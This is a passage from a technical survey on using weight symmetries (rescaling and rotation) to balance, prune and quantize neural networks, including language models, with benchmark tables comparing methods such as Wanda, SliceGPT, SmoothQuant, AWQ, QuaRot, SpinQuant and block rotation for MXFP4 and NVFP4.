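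The algorithm goes through the hidden layers in order. For each neuron, it computes the norm L of the incoming weights and the norm R of the outgoing weights, multiplies the incoming weights by √(R/L), and divides the outgoing weights by the same number. A neuron with incoming weight u = 0.1 and outgoing weight v = 10 gets a factor of 10, which makes both weights 1 in one step. In a deep network, balancing one layer upsets the balance of adjacent layers, so the algorithm repeats the pass through the layers. The paper proves that the weights converge to a unique minimum, provided each hidden neuron has at least one nonzero incoming and one nonzero outgoing weight.

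The measured benefit of balancing is in training. Stock, Graham and colleagues ran one balancing cycle after every training step, which doesn't change the network's current outputs but does change the next gradient. They compared this with batch normalization and group normalization, two common methods that standardize activations. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet test images that ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, classified correctly. ImageNet is a set of photographs in 1,000 categories.

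| Images per training step | Baseline | Batch normalization | Group normalization | Equi-normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 66.20 | 68.01 | 68.94 | 69.70 |
| 64 | 68.60 | 69.38 | 68.90 | 70.10 |
| 128 | 69.20 | 70.83 | 70.69 | 71.03 |
| 256 | 69.58 | 71.37 | 70.64 | 71.14 |

The baseline and the balanced network both kept a single batch normalization layer at the end. Balancing helped most with small batches, where batch normalization has too few images to compute reliable statistics. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, balancing alone raised a convolutional network's accuracy only from 88.94% to 89.31%. Balancing combined with batch normalization reached 91.35%. Results on the deeper ResNet-50 were unsatisfactory. The method required replacing that network's fixed skip connections with learned ones, which made the network hard to train without batch normalization.

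None of these experiments perturbed the weights of a trained model. The paper also acknowledges that the smallest norm is probably not the best criterion for training. Path-conditioned training, covered in a later section, uses a different criterion.

*Weight-Balancing Fixes and Flows for Deep Learning* (Saul, 2023) generalizes the objective to a family of norms that first combine the weights within each row or column of a matrix and then combine the results. Its algorithm updates the scaling factors of all hidden neurons in parallel, without a learning rate, and the norm falls steadily to its global minimum. Saul also derives a way of training that keeps the weights balanced throughout. For the sum of squares, this is ordinary gradient descent in the limit of tiny steps, but other norms require a modified version. The paper does not report a gain in tolerance to noise.

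Terin instead adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is the square of log(incoming norm / outgoing norm), averaged over hidden neurons and multiplied by a strength λ. Unlike weight decay, which shrinks all the weights, it doesn't depend on their overall size. However, it doesn't exactly preserve the network's outputs. Its gradient changes the smaller norm proportionally faster than the larger one, so the product of the two norms drifts until the neuron is balanced, whereas a rescaling that left the outputs unchanged would preserve that product. The drift is small near balance.

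On the toy regression problem with 20 hidden neurons, a weak penalty (λ = 0.05) gave a validation error of 0.5156, against 0.5169 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. A strong penalty (λ = 0.5) raised the error to 0.63. At a learning rate of 0.02, training was unstable without the penalty and stable with λ = 0.2, but the stable runs had a higher error (0.568 against 0.521). The penalty may make training steadier, but this experiment gives little reason to expect it to produce a better model.

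### Training may already have balanced the weights

How much balancing can improve a trained model depends on how unbalanced training left it. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, preserves each neuron's imbalance exactly. For a ReLU neuron with incoming weights u and outgoing weights v,

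d/dt (‖u‖² − ‖v‖²) = 0.

Under gradient flow, the rescaling symmetry keeps the difference between ‖u‖² and ‖v‖² constant. Increasing u by a tiny percentage and decreasing v by the same percentage doesn't change the loss, so u·∇ᵤL = v·∇ᵥL, where ∇ᵤL and ∇ᵥL are the gradients of the loss with respect to u and v. Gradient flow changes ‖u‖² at the rate −2u·∇ᵤL and ‖v‖² at the rate −2v·∇ᵥL, and these rates are equal.

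Suppose a neuron starts at u = 0.1 and v = 10, and training has to double its output. It ends at about u = 0.2 and v = 10, so v is still about 50 times as large as u. If it started at u = v = 1, it would end at about u = v = 1.41. Common initialization schemes start with small differences between layers, and Du and colleagues suggest that this explains why layers in trained networks tend to have similar magnitudes.

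Weight decay removes the imbalance that gradient flow would preserve. It adds −λw to the rate of change of every weight w, so the difference ‖u‖² − ‖v‖² shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt). With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the difference halves about every 35,000 steps of plain gradient descent.

A network at a local minimum of the penalized loss must be balanced, because otherwise a small rescaling would lower the penalty without changing the rest of the loss. Stock, Harvey and colleagues prove this for recurrent networks and a range of penalties, and *PathProx* (2022) proves a version for the global minimum of layered networks. Lindsey and Menon (2025), in *Regularization Implies Balancedness in the Deep Linear Network*, show that in networks without activation functions, following the sum of squared weights downhill among weights that give the same outputs leads to balance exponentially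 fast. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, extend the link between minimum norm and balance to tree-shaped networks that multiply signals together.

Training stops before it reaches an exact minimum, so some imbalance remains. In the 256-neuron networks, the imbalance stayed constant when they were trained without a penalty. With a penalty, it fell well below the level that Stock, Harvey and colleagues found after randomly shuffling the rows of the cost matrix. Simulations in *A Theory of Synaptic Neural Balance* (2024) suggest that balancing before training, or between training steps, can still speed up learning and improve the final result.

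The exact conservation law also depends on the optimizer. Adam, which is common in language-model training, scales each weight's step separately, so the two squared norms no longer have to change at the same rate. Only measurement can show how balanced a particular language model is, but minimizing the sum of squares again may change very little if developers trained the model for a long time with weight decay.

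### Balance depends on the cost

A model that weight decay has balanced may still be unbalanced under another cost function. In the 256-neuron experiment, training had already penalized the squared weights, yet balancing still helped, because the cost function for activity noise also depends on how often each neuron is on.

The same thing can happen with weight noise. For example, a neuron might have four incoming weights of 1 and one outgoing weight of 2. The squares add up to 4 on each side, so weight decay would not change the neuron's scale. The absolute values add up to 4 and 2, so balancing them means multiplying the incoming weights by 0.71. But if the inputs are independent standard normal variables and every weight has the same absolute noise, then by the formula from the previous section, multiplying the incoming weights by 1.41 minimizes the variance of the output error, lowering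 it by 20%. Balancing the absolute values would raise it by 70%.

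## Pruning after a change of coordinates

Magnitude pruning, the simplest way to prune a network, sets the smallest weights to zero on the assumption that they matter least. But rescaling can make almost any weight small without changing what the network computes.

Suppose two ReLU neurons receive the same positive input x and their outputs are added. Neuron A has an incoming weight of 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 10, so it contributes x. Neuron B's incoming and outgoing weights are both 0.5, so it contributes 0.25x. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.1 first, which reduces the total output from 1.25x to 0.25x, a loss of 80%. If we first rescale both of A's weights to 1, the function stays the same, but the same pruning rule now removes one of B's weights, because they are the smallest. That leaves an output of x, a loss of 20%.

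Balancing the weights before pruning would solve the problem here. Another solution is to rank the weights by a score that rescaling cannot change.

### Scores that ignore rescaling

Gonon and colleagues derive such a score from their path-lifting bound. A weight's score is the sum of the absolute path products over all paths that contain it. Both of A's weights score 1 and both of B's score 0.25, however we rescale the neurons. If every input value is between -1 and 1, removing several weights changes the output by at most the sum of their scores.

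Each weight's score is the weight times the derivative of the path norm with respect to it. For A's incoming weight, the score is 0.1 × 10 = 1. One forward and one backward pass are therefore enough to score the whole network, without any data. For ResNet-18 this took 32 milliseconds, compared with 3.2 milliseconds for computing magnitudes.

The score was tested on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. In some runs, each channel in selected layers was first multiplied by a random factor of 1, 128 or 4,096, and the next layer was rescaled to keep the network's outputs unchanged. After pruning, the surviving weights were reset to their values from epoch 5 and retrained for 85 epochs, so the results depend only on which weights survived. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly, which was 67.7% for the unpruned network.

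| Share of weights pruned | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path score, with or without rescaling | 68.6 | 68.8 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 66.0 |
| Magnitude, original weights | 69.0 | 69.0 | 68.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Magnitude, randomly rescaled weights | 68.8 | 68.7 | 63.1 | 57.5 | 15.8 |

Random rescaling ruined magnitude pruning at high sparsity but did not affect the path score. On the original weights, however, magnitude pruning did slightly better than the path score at every sparsity level. Ordinary training had left the weights at scales where magnitude was a good guide to which ones to prune, so an invariant score gave no improvement. An invariant score protects against bad scaling, whether accidental or deliberate.

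Some older scores are also invariant in theory. Optimal Brain Damage (1989) scores a weight θ with curvature h by ½hθ², which estimates how much the loss will rise if the weight is set to zero. Multiplying the weight by λ divides its curvature by λ², so the score stays the same. Gonon and colleagues prove this but note that the invariance is lost under a common shortcut that estimates all the curvatures from one random vector.

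Berman, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances*, derive a similar score from how far pruning a weight moves the network's predictions. Their simplest version is √I·|θ|, where θ is the weight and I is its Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the weight. Rescaling leaves this score unchanged too. They pruned small networks from 0% to 100% without retraining and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where 1 means no loss of accuracy until the last weight is removed. For a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, magnitude pruning scored 0.678, Fisher information alone 0.484, and the combined score, recomputed after each pruning step, 0.791. The full pruning run took 37 seconds with the combined score and 7 with magnitude pruning. A more exact version of the score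 took 4.6 days and did no better.

That is a gain over magnitude pruning, but invariance alone probably doesn't explain it. Fisher information is computed by running the network on data, so it also reflects which inputs are large and which outputs are sensitive. The path score, which is also invariant but uses no data, brought no gain on the original ResNet-18. The largest network that Berman and colleagues tested had about 546,000 weights, so their results provide little evidence about language models.

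### How language-model pruning responds to rescaling

Magnitude pruning works badly on large language models, partly because a few coordinates of their hidden vectors are about 100 times larger than the rest. A weight of 0.1 on an input of 100 contributes more than a weight of 1 on an input of 1. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced a method called Wanda that takes this into account. It scores the weight from input j to output i by

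|Wᵢⱼ|·‖Xⱼ‖,

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the norm of input j over some sample text. Wanda then removes the same share of the lowest-scoring weights from each output's row.

Rescaling the neurons doesn't change which weights Wanda removes. Suppose we multiply a channel's up-projection weights in a gated MLP by 10 and divide its down-projection weights by 10. In the down-projection, the channel's input is ten times larger and its weights are ten times smaller, so the scores stay the same. In the up-projection, every score in the channel's row is ten times larger, but Wanda only compares weights within a row, so the ranking within the row stays the same. If Wanda ranked all the weights in the layer together, rescaling would change which ones it removed.

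Sun and colleagues removed half the weights from the linear layers of LLaMA models and, without retraining, measured average accuracy on seven tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 59.99% to 46.94% with magnitude pruning and to 54.21% with Wanda. The 65-billion-parameter model fell from 66.97% to 62.74% with magnitude pruning and to 66.67% with Wanda. Wanda needed 128 text sequences and one forward pass. SparseGPT, which also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate, reached 54.94% on the smaller model and 66.30% on the larger one, but its scores take far longer to compute than Wanda's.

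These gains come mostly from using information about the inputs, which also brings the invariance. Only some of Wanda's successors keep that invariance. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the input norm with the norm of differences between pairs of inputs, which scales in the same way, so the rescaling still cancels. A second version of the score uses only the pairs that a neuron separates most strongly relative to the distance between them. Rescaling the input channels changes those distances, so it can change which pairs are used. *RT-Lynx* (2026) describes another successor, BaWA, which compresses large norms with power functions, and this generally breaks the cancellation. If a score used the square root of the input norm, for example, multiplying an input by 100 and dividing its weight by 100 would divide the score by 10.

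### Rotating before pruning

Rescaling changes the sizes of weights but not which connections they belong to. A rotation mixes coordinates, so zeroing one weight in the rotated basis changes several weights in the original one. The choice of basis therefore determines which smaller networks pruning can produce. No scoring rule can remove this dependence, but engineers can take advantage of it when they choose the basis.

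The earlier example of two equal weights also applies to hidden vectors. If two coordinates are always equal, a 45-degree rotation can move their whole length into one of them, which no rescaling can do. The other coordinate is then always zero, so deleting it loses no information.

*SliceGPT* (2024) applied this idea to the residual stream of language models, which can be rotated freely when the normalization is RMSNorm. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the data's squared length they carry. SliceGPT rotates the stream into these directions, then deletes the ones that carry the least, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. If Z holds the hidden vectors and Q the directions kept, PCA minimizes ‖Z − ZQQᵀ‖², in the notation of a follow-up, *IrekoGPT* (2026).

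That preserves the hidden vectors as well as possible, but the next layer may give little weight to a large direction or amplify a small one. *WUSPruner* (Tang, Alistarh and Shen, 2026) instead minimizes the error in the next layer's output. As in attention, an invertible matrix G and its inverse can go between the inputs X and the weights W, and pruning then deletes k of the d coordinates in the middle. Whatever G is, the remaining product has a rank of at most d − k. By a classical theorem, no matrix of that rank can approximate XW with a squared error below the sum of the k smallest squared singular values of XW. *WUSPruner* constructs a G that reaches this limit.

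Changing the basis before pruning can greatly reduce the error. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated inputs of unit norm over the sample, and XW has singular values 10 and 1. If both rows of W are equally large, deleting either input coordinate in the original basis gives a squared error of 50.5, out of a total squared output of 101. In the best basis, deleting one coordinate gives a squared error of only 1. Rescaling the individual coordinates of that basis does not change the error, so the gain comes entirely from mixing coordinates.

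The theorem covers one linear layer with fixed inputs. The practical method works on blocks of coordinates to save computation. Tang and colleagues compared this method with SliceGPT and Wanda-sp, a version of Wanda that removes whole dimensions in the original basis. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks after 25% compression.

| Model | Unpruned | Wanda-sp | SliceGPT | WUSPruner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
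| Llama3-8B | 61.4 | 34.9 | 38.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.9 | 39.7 | 42.0 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3 | 41.6 | 41.0 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.7 | 51.9 | 47.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.2 | 56.4 | 56.0 | 63.9 |

WUSPruner did best on every model, but SliceGPT did worse than Wanda-sp on three of the five, so rotating towards the wrong objective doesn't reliably help. The methods differ in which parts of the model they shrink, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the basis. Even the best results are far below those of the unpruned models.

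### Concentrating importance in fewer weights

Removing individual weights does less damage than removing whole dimensions. *DenoiseRotator* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rotates a model so that a smaller share of its weights carries most of the importance, and then prunes it with an existing method. It divides the importance scores in each row or column by their total, so that they add up to 1 like probabilities, and trains the rotations to minimize the entropy of these numbers. Entropy falls as importance becomes more concentrated, from 0.69 for two scores of 0.5 to zero for scores of 1 and 0. The original weights stay frozen during this training.

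Each transformer layer gets one rotation of the residual stream and another between the value and output matrices. The next table shows results with SparseGPT. Each cell lists perplexity on WikiText-2, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better), followed by average accuracy in percent on five tasks. The 2:4 pattern removes two of every four consecutive weights, which lets some graphics processors run the model faster.

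| Model | Unpruned | 50% pruned | 50%, rotated | 2:4 pruned | 2:4, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5.95 / 74.21 | 6.94 / 71.76 | 6.38 / 73.46 | 9.71 / 66.18 | 7.30 / 70.98 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 6.14 / 72.72 | 9.57 / 66.88 | 7.60 / 69.58 | 17.67 / 55.95 | 10.01 / 66.11 |
| LLaMA3 70B | 2.86 / 80.05 | 5.99 / 76.66 | 4.61 / 78.54 | 10.97 / 69.16 | 6.25 / 76.37 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3.88 / 78.69 | 4.94 / 78.25 | 4.78 / 78.42 | 7.19 / 75.43 | 5.85 / 77.16 |

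The rotation helped in every case, and it helped most where pruning had done the most damage. With Wanda, it also raised the accuracy of LLaMA3 8B under the 2:4 pattern from 51.03% to 64.22%. Rescaling already has no effect on which weights Wanda prunes, so that gain can't come from correcting a bad scale. These results support changing the basis much more strongly than the ResNet-18 experiment supports invariance, because the rotation helped with models as their developers released them.

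*Sequential Functional Structured Tucker Compression for Large Language Model Attentions* (2026) rotates compressed attention weights to fit the 2:4 pattern, but only when the rotation preserves enough additional squared weight. *RoShift* (2026) prunes activations instead of weights. In tests on five language models, rotation let it skip a larger share of the activations in the final layer, which turns hidden vectors into token scores.

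### What a better basis costs

A single rotation of the whole residual stream could be folded into the existing weights, but Gu and colleagues use a different rotation in each layer, which leaves an extra matrix between layers. For LLaMA3 8B, these matrices add about 0.5 billion parameters, or 6.7% of the original model, and reduce the 2:4 pruning speedup from 1.33 times to 1.24 times. Training the rotations for the 70-billion-parameter model took about 28 hours on one A100 GPU. Shorter training may be enough, since on LLaMA3 8B the first 100 of 2,000 steps took about seven minutes and produced nearly all of the improvement in perplexity.

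WUSPruner also inserts small matrices, but Tang and colleagues count them in the compressed size. At 25% sparsity, the pruned model still ran 1.14 times as fast as the original.

ReLU doesn't commute with rotations, so rotating the hidden neurons of an ordinary ReLU layer also leaves an extra matrix. *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance* (Ning and Rangaraju, 2025) avoids the extra matrix by introducing an activation function that commutes with rotations within each of two groups of coordinates. In an image classifier tested on CIFAR-10, changing the basis raised the share of parameters that could be reliably pruned without fine-tuning from about 30% to 70%. But the new activation function and other necessary changes had already lowered accuracy by 4.52% compared with a ReLU network.

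Choosing a basis also requires sample text, and the choice of text can affect the result. Gu and colleagues used 128 sequences from C4, a collection of web pages, and their perplexity gains carried over to WikiText-2. Tang and colleagues calibrated on WikiText for the comparison above. On Llama3-8B, SliceGPT had a perplexity of 12.1 on WikiText-2 but 116.1 on the Penn Treebank, another collection of English text, while WUSPruner had 14.8 and 24.8. A basis that preserves performance on encyclopedia text may not preserve rarer behaviour equally well, including refusals. A later section examines the loss of refusals under pruning.

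## Quantization after rescaling and rotation

Engineers use weight symmetries most in quantization. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) classifies 43 published methods that change a model's coordinates before rounding without changing the function it computes. Most of the competitive research recipes for 4-bit language models now start with such a step.

### Rounding with a shared scale

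To quantize a group of numbers, software typically finds the largest absolute value, divides it by the largest integer the format can hold, and uses the result as the step size, or scale, for the whole group. It then rounds each number to a whole number of steps.

When the group (14, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8) is quantized to 4-bit integers from −7 to 7, its largest value sets the step at 14/7 = 2. The 14 is represented exactly, but each 0.8 rounds to zero. Without the 14, the step would be about 0.11 and every 0.8 would be represented exactly.

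Storing a separate full-precision scale for every number would cancel the storage savings from quantization, so engineers choose a group of numbers to share each scale. The group can be a whole matrix, the incoming weights of one output neuron (per-channel quantization), or a block of perhaps 16 to 128 consecutive numbers. Smaller groups limit the error an outlier can cause, but they need more storage for scales and more complicated arithmetic.

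### Equalizing the ranges of two layers

Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*, used rescaling to restore accuracy that a network had lost to 8-bit rounding. The network, MobileNetV2, is a small image classifier designed for phones. It classified 71.72% of ImageNet's validation images correctly at full precision, but only 0.12% after rounding with one scale per layer. Some channels had much larger weights than others in the same layer, so the channels with small weights lost nearly all their precision.

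Suppose a layer has two channels whose incoming weights reach 10 and 0.1 in absolute value. In the next layer, their outgoing weights reach 0.1 and 10. Signed 8-bit integers run from −127 to 127, so the first layer's step is 10/127, or about 0.079. The small channel's weights lie within 1.27 steps of zero, so they can only round to −1, 0 or 1, which are three of the 255 available levels. The other channel has the same problem in the next layer.

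We can now divide the first channel's incoming weights by 10 and multiply its outgoing weights by 10, and do the opposite for the second channel. All four ranges become 1, so the step is 1/127 in both layers and each channel gets 255 levels. This rescaling doesn't change the function a ReLU network computes.

For the general rule, let rᵢ and tᵢ be the largest absolute incoming and outgoing weights of channel i, and let R and T be the largest in each whole layer. Nagel and colleagues measure a channel's precision by its share of the layer's range, and they maximize

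Σᵢ (rᵢ/R)(tᵢ/T).

Rescaling channel i by sᵢ turns rᵢ into rᵢ/sᵢ and tᵢ into sᵢtᵢ. The product rᵢtᵢ doesn't change, so the only way to raise the sum is to lower RT. But R is at least as large as every rᵢ/sᵢ, and T is at least as large as every sᵢtᵢ, so RT can't go below the largest rᵢtᵢ. Making the two ranges of every channel equal reaches this limit:

sᵢ = √(rᵢ/tᵢ).

Both ranges then equal √(rᵢtᵢ), the geometric mean of the original two. In the example, the sum rises from 0.02 to 2. Other choices of scale also reach the limit, because only the channel with the largest product constrains the answer. Nagel and colleagues chose equal ranges to spread the rounding error evenly between the layers. Equalizing the ranges is the balancing step of equi-normalization, with the largest weight in place of the norm.

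Equalization raised MobileNetV2's 8-bit accuracy from 0.11% to 69.91% without any data or training. Rescaling isn't an exact symmetry of this network because its ReLU6 activations clip at 6, and that fixed limit doesn't rescale with the weights. Nagel and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU6 with ordinary ReLU, which lowered full-precision accuracy by 0.02 points. A further step, which approximately moves large biases into the next layer, lowered full-precision accuracy to 71.57% but raised 8-bit accuracy to 70.92%.

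Nearly all of this gain disappears when every channel has its own scale. Per-channel quantization reached 70.65% without equalization and 70.93% with it, a gain of 0.28 points instead of almost 70. Each neuron's quantization step scales with its incoming weights, so rescaling those weights leaves the integers unchanged.

Equalization can still help on the outgoing side, because a neuron in the next layer reads from many channels and its incoming weights share one scale. In the example, its weight of 0.1 still shares a scale with a weight of 10, so it rounds to a single step unless we equalize them. Equalization also changes the ranges of the activations, which shared one scale per layer in this test.

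MobileNetV2 is also an extreme case. ResNet-18 lost only half a percentage point of accuracy at 8 bits with one scale per layer, so equalization could recover little. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) describes uneven channel ranges as a big problem for per-tensor quantization and a smaller one when the scales are finer-grained.

### Moving activation outliers into the weights

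In language models, activations are harder to round than weights because a few coordinates of the hidden vectors can be about 100 times larger than the rest. Giving each activation channel its own scale would solve this. But a linear layer multiplies each channel by a weight and adds up the products, and with per-channel scales the chip couldn't add those products as integers and apply one scale at the end.

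*SmoothQuant* (2022) shifts part of each outlier into the weights instead. It divides activation channel j by a factor sⱼ and multiplies the weights that read this channel by sⱼ, where

sⱼ = max|Xⱼ|^α / max|Wⱼ|^(1−α).

Here Xⱼ contains the channel's values on some sample text, Wⱼ contains the weights that read it, and α controls how much of the outlier moves into the weights. At α = 0.5, the rule again sets both ranges to their geometric mean, with activations in place of the first layer's weights. A channel with activations up to 100 and weights up to 1 gets a factor of 10, which brings both to 10. If the other channels have activations and weights up to 1, the activation outlier shrinks from 100 times the normal range to 10 times, but the weights also gain an outlier 10 times their normal range.

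An α of 0.5 worked well for most of the models tested. GLM-130B, where about 30% of activations were outliers, needed about 0.75, which shifts more of the difficulty of quantization to the weights. If a normalization layer comes just before the linear layer, its gains can absorb the division, so the scaling adds no computation at run time.

*AWQ* (2023) also enlarges the weights that read large activations, but for a different reason. It rounds only the weights, and errors in these weights do the most damage because large inputs multiply them. Multiplying a weight by s before rounding and dividing its input by s reduces the rounding error's effect on the output by a factor of about s. This works until the enlarged weight becomes the largest in its group, which increases the group's rounding step and makes the other weights less precise. In one test, doubling the weights in the important channels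 cut perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92, but larger factors did worse.

AWQ therefore searches for a compromise in each layer. *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which the factor for channel j is mean|Xⱼ|^α / mean|Wⱼ|^(1−α), and a grid search picks the α with the smallest error in the layer's output. The inverse factors can go into the preceding normalization layer (*Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models*, 2025).

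Scaling isn't enough when weights and activations both have only 4 bits. In the example, a range of 10 gives a 4-bit step of 1.43, so every ordinary value below 0.71 rounds to zero in both the weights and the activations. Quantizing Llama-2 7B to this precision with SmoothQuant raised its perplexity from 5.47 to 83.12.

### Rotating outliers away

A rotation can spread an outlier over many coordinates instead of moving it between two tensors, as rescaling does. Rotating the weights doesn't change the effect of isotropic noise, but it does change the effect of rounding, because rounding treats each coordinate separately.

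Most methods use n-by-n Hadamard matrices, whose entries are all +1 or −1, divided by √n to preserve length. The 4-by-4 version turns (14, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8) into (8.2, 6.6, 6.6, 6.6). The 4-bit step falls from 2 to 1.17, and nothing rounds to zero. Rounding and rotating back gives about (14.64, 0.59, 0.59, 0.59). The total squared error is 0.55, down from 1.92 without the rotation. However, the large value was exact without the rotation and now accounts for most of the error.

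A Hadamard matrix can also create an outlier, since it turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (2, 0, 0, 0). Flipping the signs of random coordinates first makes this unlikely in high dimensions. According to Jokar's survey, a random rotation reduces the ratio of the largest value to the typical one from as much as order √d to order √(log d), where d is the number of coordinates. For d = 4,096, these are 64 and about 2.9, ignoring constants.

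Jokar shows that when the values in each group share a scale and the quantization levels are evenly spaced, the best transform makes those values as equal in size as possible. DenoiseRotator does the opposite before pruning, concentrating importance in a few weights.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) applied rotations throughout a transformer, and *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2024) introduced the labels for these rotations that later papers use.

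| Rotation | What it rotates | Why the output stays the same | At run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | The residual stream | Every matrix that reads the stream contains the inverse | Merged into the weights |
| R2 | Value vectors in each attention head | The output matrix contains the inverse | Merged into the weights |
| R3 | Queries and keys, after RoPE | Rotating both leaves their dot products unchanged | Must run |
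| R4 | The input to the MLP's down-projection | The down-projection contains the inverse | Must run |

R1 and R2 use the exact symmetries of the residual stream and the value-output pair from the first section, so they can be merged into the weights. R3 can't be merged because of RoPE, and R4 can't be merged because of the MLP's gated activation, so they are applied at run time. R3 is needed only for rounding the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. A fast algorithm can apply either run-time rotation to a vector of n entries with only about n·log₂(n) additions and subtractions, instead of n² multiplications.

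When QuaRot used 4 bits for weights, activations and the cache, Llama-2 7B's perplexity rose from 5.47 at full precision to 6.10. Llama-2 70B's perplexity rose from 3.32 to 3.79, and its average accuracy on six tasks fell from 77.07% to 75.98%. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, a block of the 70B model processed prompts up to 3.33 times as fast as the 16-bit version. These results used GPTQ, a rounding method that adjusts the weights it hasn't yet rounded to compensate for earlier errors.

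Some rotations work much better than others. Liu and colleagues tried 100 random rotations on Llama-2 7B at 4 bits, and average accuracy was 13 percentage points higher with the best than with the worst. Random Hadamard matrices did better than other random rotations, but accuracy still varied by as much as 6 points among them. *DFRot* (2024) traced the Hadamard advantage to a few rare tokens with massive activations.

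SpinQuant therefore learns R1 and R2, adjusting them to lower the quantized model's loss while keeping the original weights frozen. With everything at 4 bits, LLaMA-3 8B averaged 65.5% on eight tasks with the learned rotations and 63.3% with QuaRot, compared with 69.6% at full precision. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) describes FlatQuant, which learns a separate invertible matrix for each linear layer. These matrices can stretch the coordinates as well as rotate them.

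### Rotation with small-block formats

Most of these methods targeted integer formats in which a whole row or token shares one scale. Recent chips support two 4-bit floating-point formats in which much smaller groups of numbers share a scale. Both formats store each number as 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6 times the scale. In MXFP4, 32 numbers share a scale that must be a power of two, for a total of 4.25 bits per number. In NVFP4, 16 numbers share a more precise 8-bit scale, for a total of 4.5 bits per number.

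An outlier in a block of 32 or 16 values can degrade only the other values in that block, but rotating the whole vector spreads the outlier into every block. *Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* (2025) measured this effect on activations from LLaMA-3 8B. Full rotation removed nearly all of the roughly 1% of values above 3, but it raised the share above 1.5 from about 5% to 11%. More than 70% of the ordinary blocks then needed a substantially larger scale. With plain rounding to MXFP4, full rotation raised Llama-2 7B's perplexity from 7.08 to 13.09.

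Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats*, found the same problem in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows average percentage accuracy on five tasks with both weights and activations in MXFP4.

| Method | WikiText perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unquantized (16-bit) | 7.21 | 73.80 |
| Plain rounding | 8.27 | 70.09 |
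| GPTQ | 8.37 | 70.48 |
| SmoothQuant | 8.25 | 71.08 |
| AWQ | 8.25 | 70.95 |
| QuaRot, plain rounding | 10.34 | 65.52 |
| QuaRot with GPTQ | 9.12 | 68.90 |
| SpinQuant, plain rounding | 10.40 | 64.39 |
| FlatQuant | 8.03 | 71.27 |

Full rotation, the best approach for 4-bit integers a year or two earlier, did worse than no transform. Scaling helped by about one percentage point. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026), a method for quantizing to 4-bit floating-point numbers in groups of 32, still uses SmoothQuant with α = 0.5.

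Small blocks also limit what scaling can achieve. AWQ gives each input channel its own factor, but in MXFP4, 32 neighbouring channels share a scale, so uneven factors can widen the spread of values within a block. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) tested this on nine weight matrices from a DeepSeek model. Mild per-channel scaling raised the rounding error in the weights to 1.79 times that of plain rounding, while using one factor per block left the error unchanged. Weight error is a somewhat unfair measure of AWQ, which allows larger errors in unimportant weights to reduce the error in the output.

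Rotating each block of 32 separately solves the problem for MXFP4, because an outlier then stays in its own block. The next table gives results from the block-rotation paper for LLaMA-3 8B with 4-bit weights and activations. Accuracy is again an average over five tasks, but they are not the same five as before.

| Method | WikiText perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unquantized (16-bit) | 6.14 | 65.85 |
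| Plain rounding | 8.23 | 60.61 |
| GPTQ | 7.68 | 61.48 |
| GPTQ, full random rotation | 7.68 | 61.57 |
| GPTQ, full learned rotation (SpinQuant) | 7.62 | 61.93 |
| GPTQ, random block rotation | 7.14 | 63.54 |
| GPTQ, learned block rotation | 7.13 | 63.39 |

Once the rotation matched the block size, learning it made almost no difference for this model.

NVFP4 behaves differently. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) explains this by modeling the original values with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, and the rotated values with a normal distribution. Rounding does less damage to the Laplace values when groups are small and to the normal values when groups are large. Rotation should therefore help only above some group size, and with NVFP4's finer scales, a group of 16 values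 is below that size.

The other reason is the largest value in each block. NVFP4's scale is precise enough to store this value almost exactly, and rotation removes that advantage, as in the earlier example, where 14 became 14.64. Rotation removes less of an advantage from MXFP4, which often rounds or clips the largest value anyway. Its scale is a power of two, and the standard rule puts the block's largest value somewhere between 4 and 8 on a grid that stops at 6.

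In *MXFP4 for LLM Inference*, Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026) confirmed the difference on six Llama and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over many configurations, rotating blocks of 32 raised accuracy by 1.17 percentage points with MXFP4 and lowered it by 0.45 with NVFP4. GPTQ raised accuracy by 1.32 points with MXFP4 and 0.78 with NVFP4. Results varied a lot around these averages, and the best NVFP4 recipe for four of the six models included some rotation, as did the best MXFP4 recipe for each of the six.

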